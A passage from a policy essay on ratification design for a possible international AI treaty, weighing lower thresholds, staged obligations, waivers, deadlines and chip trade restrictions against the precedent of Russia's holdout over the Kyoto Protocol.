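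In September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen asked Trump to negotiate an AI agreement with Xi and to consider a mutual pause in AI development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). In their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they called for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They cited the verified nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

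Seventeen senators are far short of 67, and asking a president to consider a pause is easier than voting for one. Still, the letter shows that the subject has supporters in the Senate before any treaty text exists.

An American threat to refuse ratification would also be more believable because of the Senate. A president could tell other governments, perhaps sincerely, that he needed better terms to win the last few votes. They would have trouble knowing whether this was true, and European negotiators misjudged the Senate in this way before Kyoto.

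Chip export controls could make it hard to secure both Chinese and US ratification. China wants looser controls, while Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, was pressing Trump for tighter ones in the same week as Van Hollen's letter. Loosening them is the concession most likely to bring China in, but it might lose votes in the Senate.

### More slack, or obligations in stages

The simplest remedy for hold-up is a lower threshold. In the example of the middle-sized host, reducing it from 70 to 65 per cent would raise the slack without B from 10 points to 15, more than H's 12. The drawback is weaker assurance, since the treaty could take effect while states with up to 35 per cent of the world's compute remained outside it. A lower threshold would also not help with the United States, because a treaty that could take effect without US ratification would leave most of the world's AI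 compute unrestricted.

A lower emissions threshold would have worked for Kyoto. New Zealand's ratification on 19 December 2002 would have met a threshold of 44 per cent, and the Protocol would have entered into force in March 2003, 23 months earlier than it did. Russia could still have joined to sell its allowances, but it would have had much less to bargain with. The treaty would have begun with less than half of the counted emissions, but Russia's absence would have done the climate little harm because Russia had no cuts to make.

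Drafters could also introduce obligations in stages. Members might report their chips once they held 30 per cent of the world's compute, open their data centres to inspectors at 60 per cent, and stop large training runs at 85 per cent. In the host example, if both B and H refused, the remaining states would have 68 per cent and could begin the first two stages. A holdout could then block only the last stage.

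That is the most valuable stage, however, so the holdout would lose only part of its bargaining power. Each percentage threshold also creates another chance for some state to become indispensable. The early stages should contain only duties that do not slow training, or they will help the holdout catch up. Reporting and inspection would meet this test fairly well and would supply the figures that a compute-weighted threshold needs.

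For Kyoto, staging would have helped only a little. The Protocol's institutions could have started work in 2002, but much of that work was already happening under the climate convention, and the targets would still not have taken effect until Russia ratified.

### Going ahead without the holdout

Under a waiver like the one in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, willing states could bind themselves to one another before the threshold was met. This would suit countries that host data centres but do not lead in AI, since they would lose little competitive ground by stopping first. It would also suit the United States and China if both were ready and a smaller state was blocking the treaty. It would not suit either of them alone, because that state would be bound without any assurance that its rival would stop too.

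A waiver would probably have helped in 2002. Russia's target required no cuts, so the European Union, Japan and Canada could have gone ahead without Russia and still got the reductions they wanted from one another. Japan and Canada might have hesitated because their costs would have been higher if they could not buy Russia's surplus allowances under the treaty. Even a waiver used only by the European Union and a few neighbours would have weakened Russia's bargaining position, because part of what its ratification offered would already have been in place.

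Provisional application would let an AI treaty start sooner still, perhaps on the day states signed it. Saving a year or two could matter a great deal because AI is developing so quickly. But members could leave easily, and senators would probably object if a president applied limits they had not approved. Provisional application would also make the holdout's ratification less urgent for willing states, while giving the holdout more to gain by training in the meantime. Which effect is larger depends on how close the holdout is to the frontier. A year of unrestricted training could be decisive for a state six months behind but may not matter much for one that is far behind.

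Between 2001 and 2004 provisional application would have done almost nothing for Kyoto, whose targets were still years away.

### Deadlines and trade restrictions

A deadline would counter the threat to delay. If the treaty lapsed unless enough states ratified within, say, two years, an indispensable state would have to choose between the treaty and no treaty. This would have helped Kyoto's supporters, because Russia's threat to wait was much more believable than a threat never to ratify. A deadline at the end of 2003 might well have led Russia to ratify that year.

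A deadline might also have killed the Protocol, because a Russian government forced to decide in 2003 could have believed Andrei Illarionov's warnings about growth. Or Russia might have guessed that the European Union would extend the deadline rather than let years of work lapse, since a threat to abandon a treaty is hard to believe from the governments that want it most.

A safer version would lower the threshold automatically after a certain date. If Kyoto's threshold had fallen from 55 to 44 per cent at the start of 2004, the Protocol would have entered into force by the beginning of April that year, and Russia would have known in advance when its veto would expire. But other states may also wait for the easier condition, as subjects in Gerber and colleagues' experiment did when they knew they would get a second attempt. Under an AI treaty, any such deadline would also give companies a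 date by which to finish their training runs.

Restrictions on trade with non-parties, which helped the Montreal Protocol attract members, can put pressure on states whose ratification the treaty does not need, but not on an indispensable state. The restrictions take effect only when the treaty does, and an indispensable state can prevent that by refusing to ratify.

Trade restrictions could be powerful against states that stayed out, because AI chips come from so few suppliers. Scher and colleagues propose that members control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and impose sanctions on non-members. A host dependent on imported chips would find this hard to resist. China would have less to fear, since it already faces export controls and is building its own chips. The United States would have even less to fear, because it is home to the largest chip designer and most of the world's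 AI compute. Members would also lose some sales and might face retaliation.

From 2001 to 2004, they would not have persuaded Russia to ratify unless the negotiators had also lowered the threshold. Even then, the European Union would have been threatening a country that supplied much of its natural gas.
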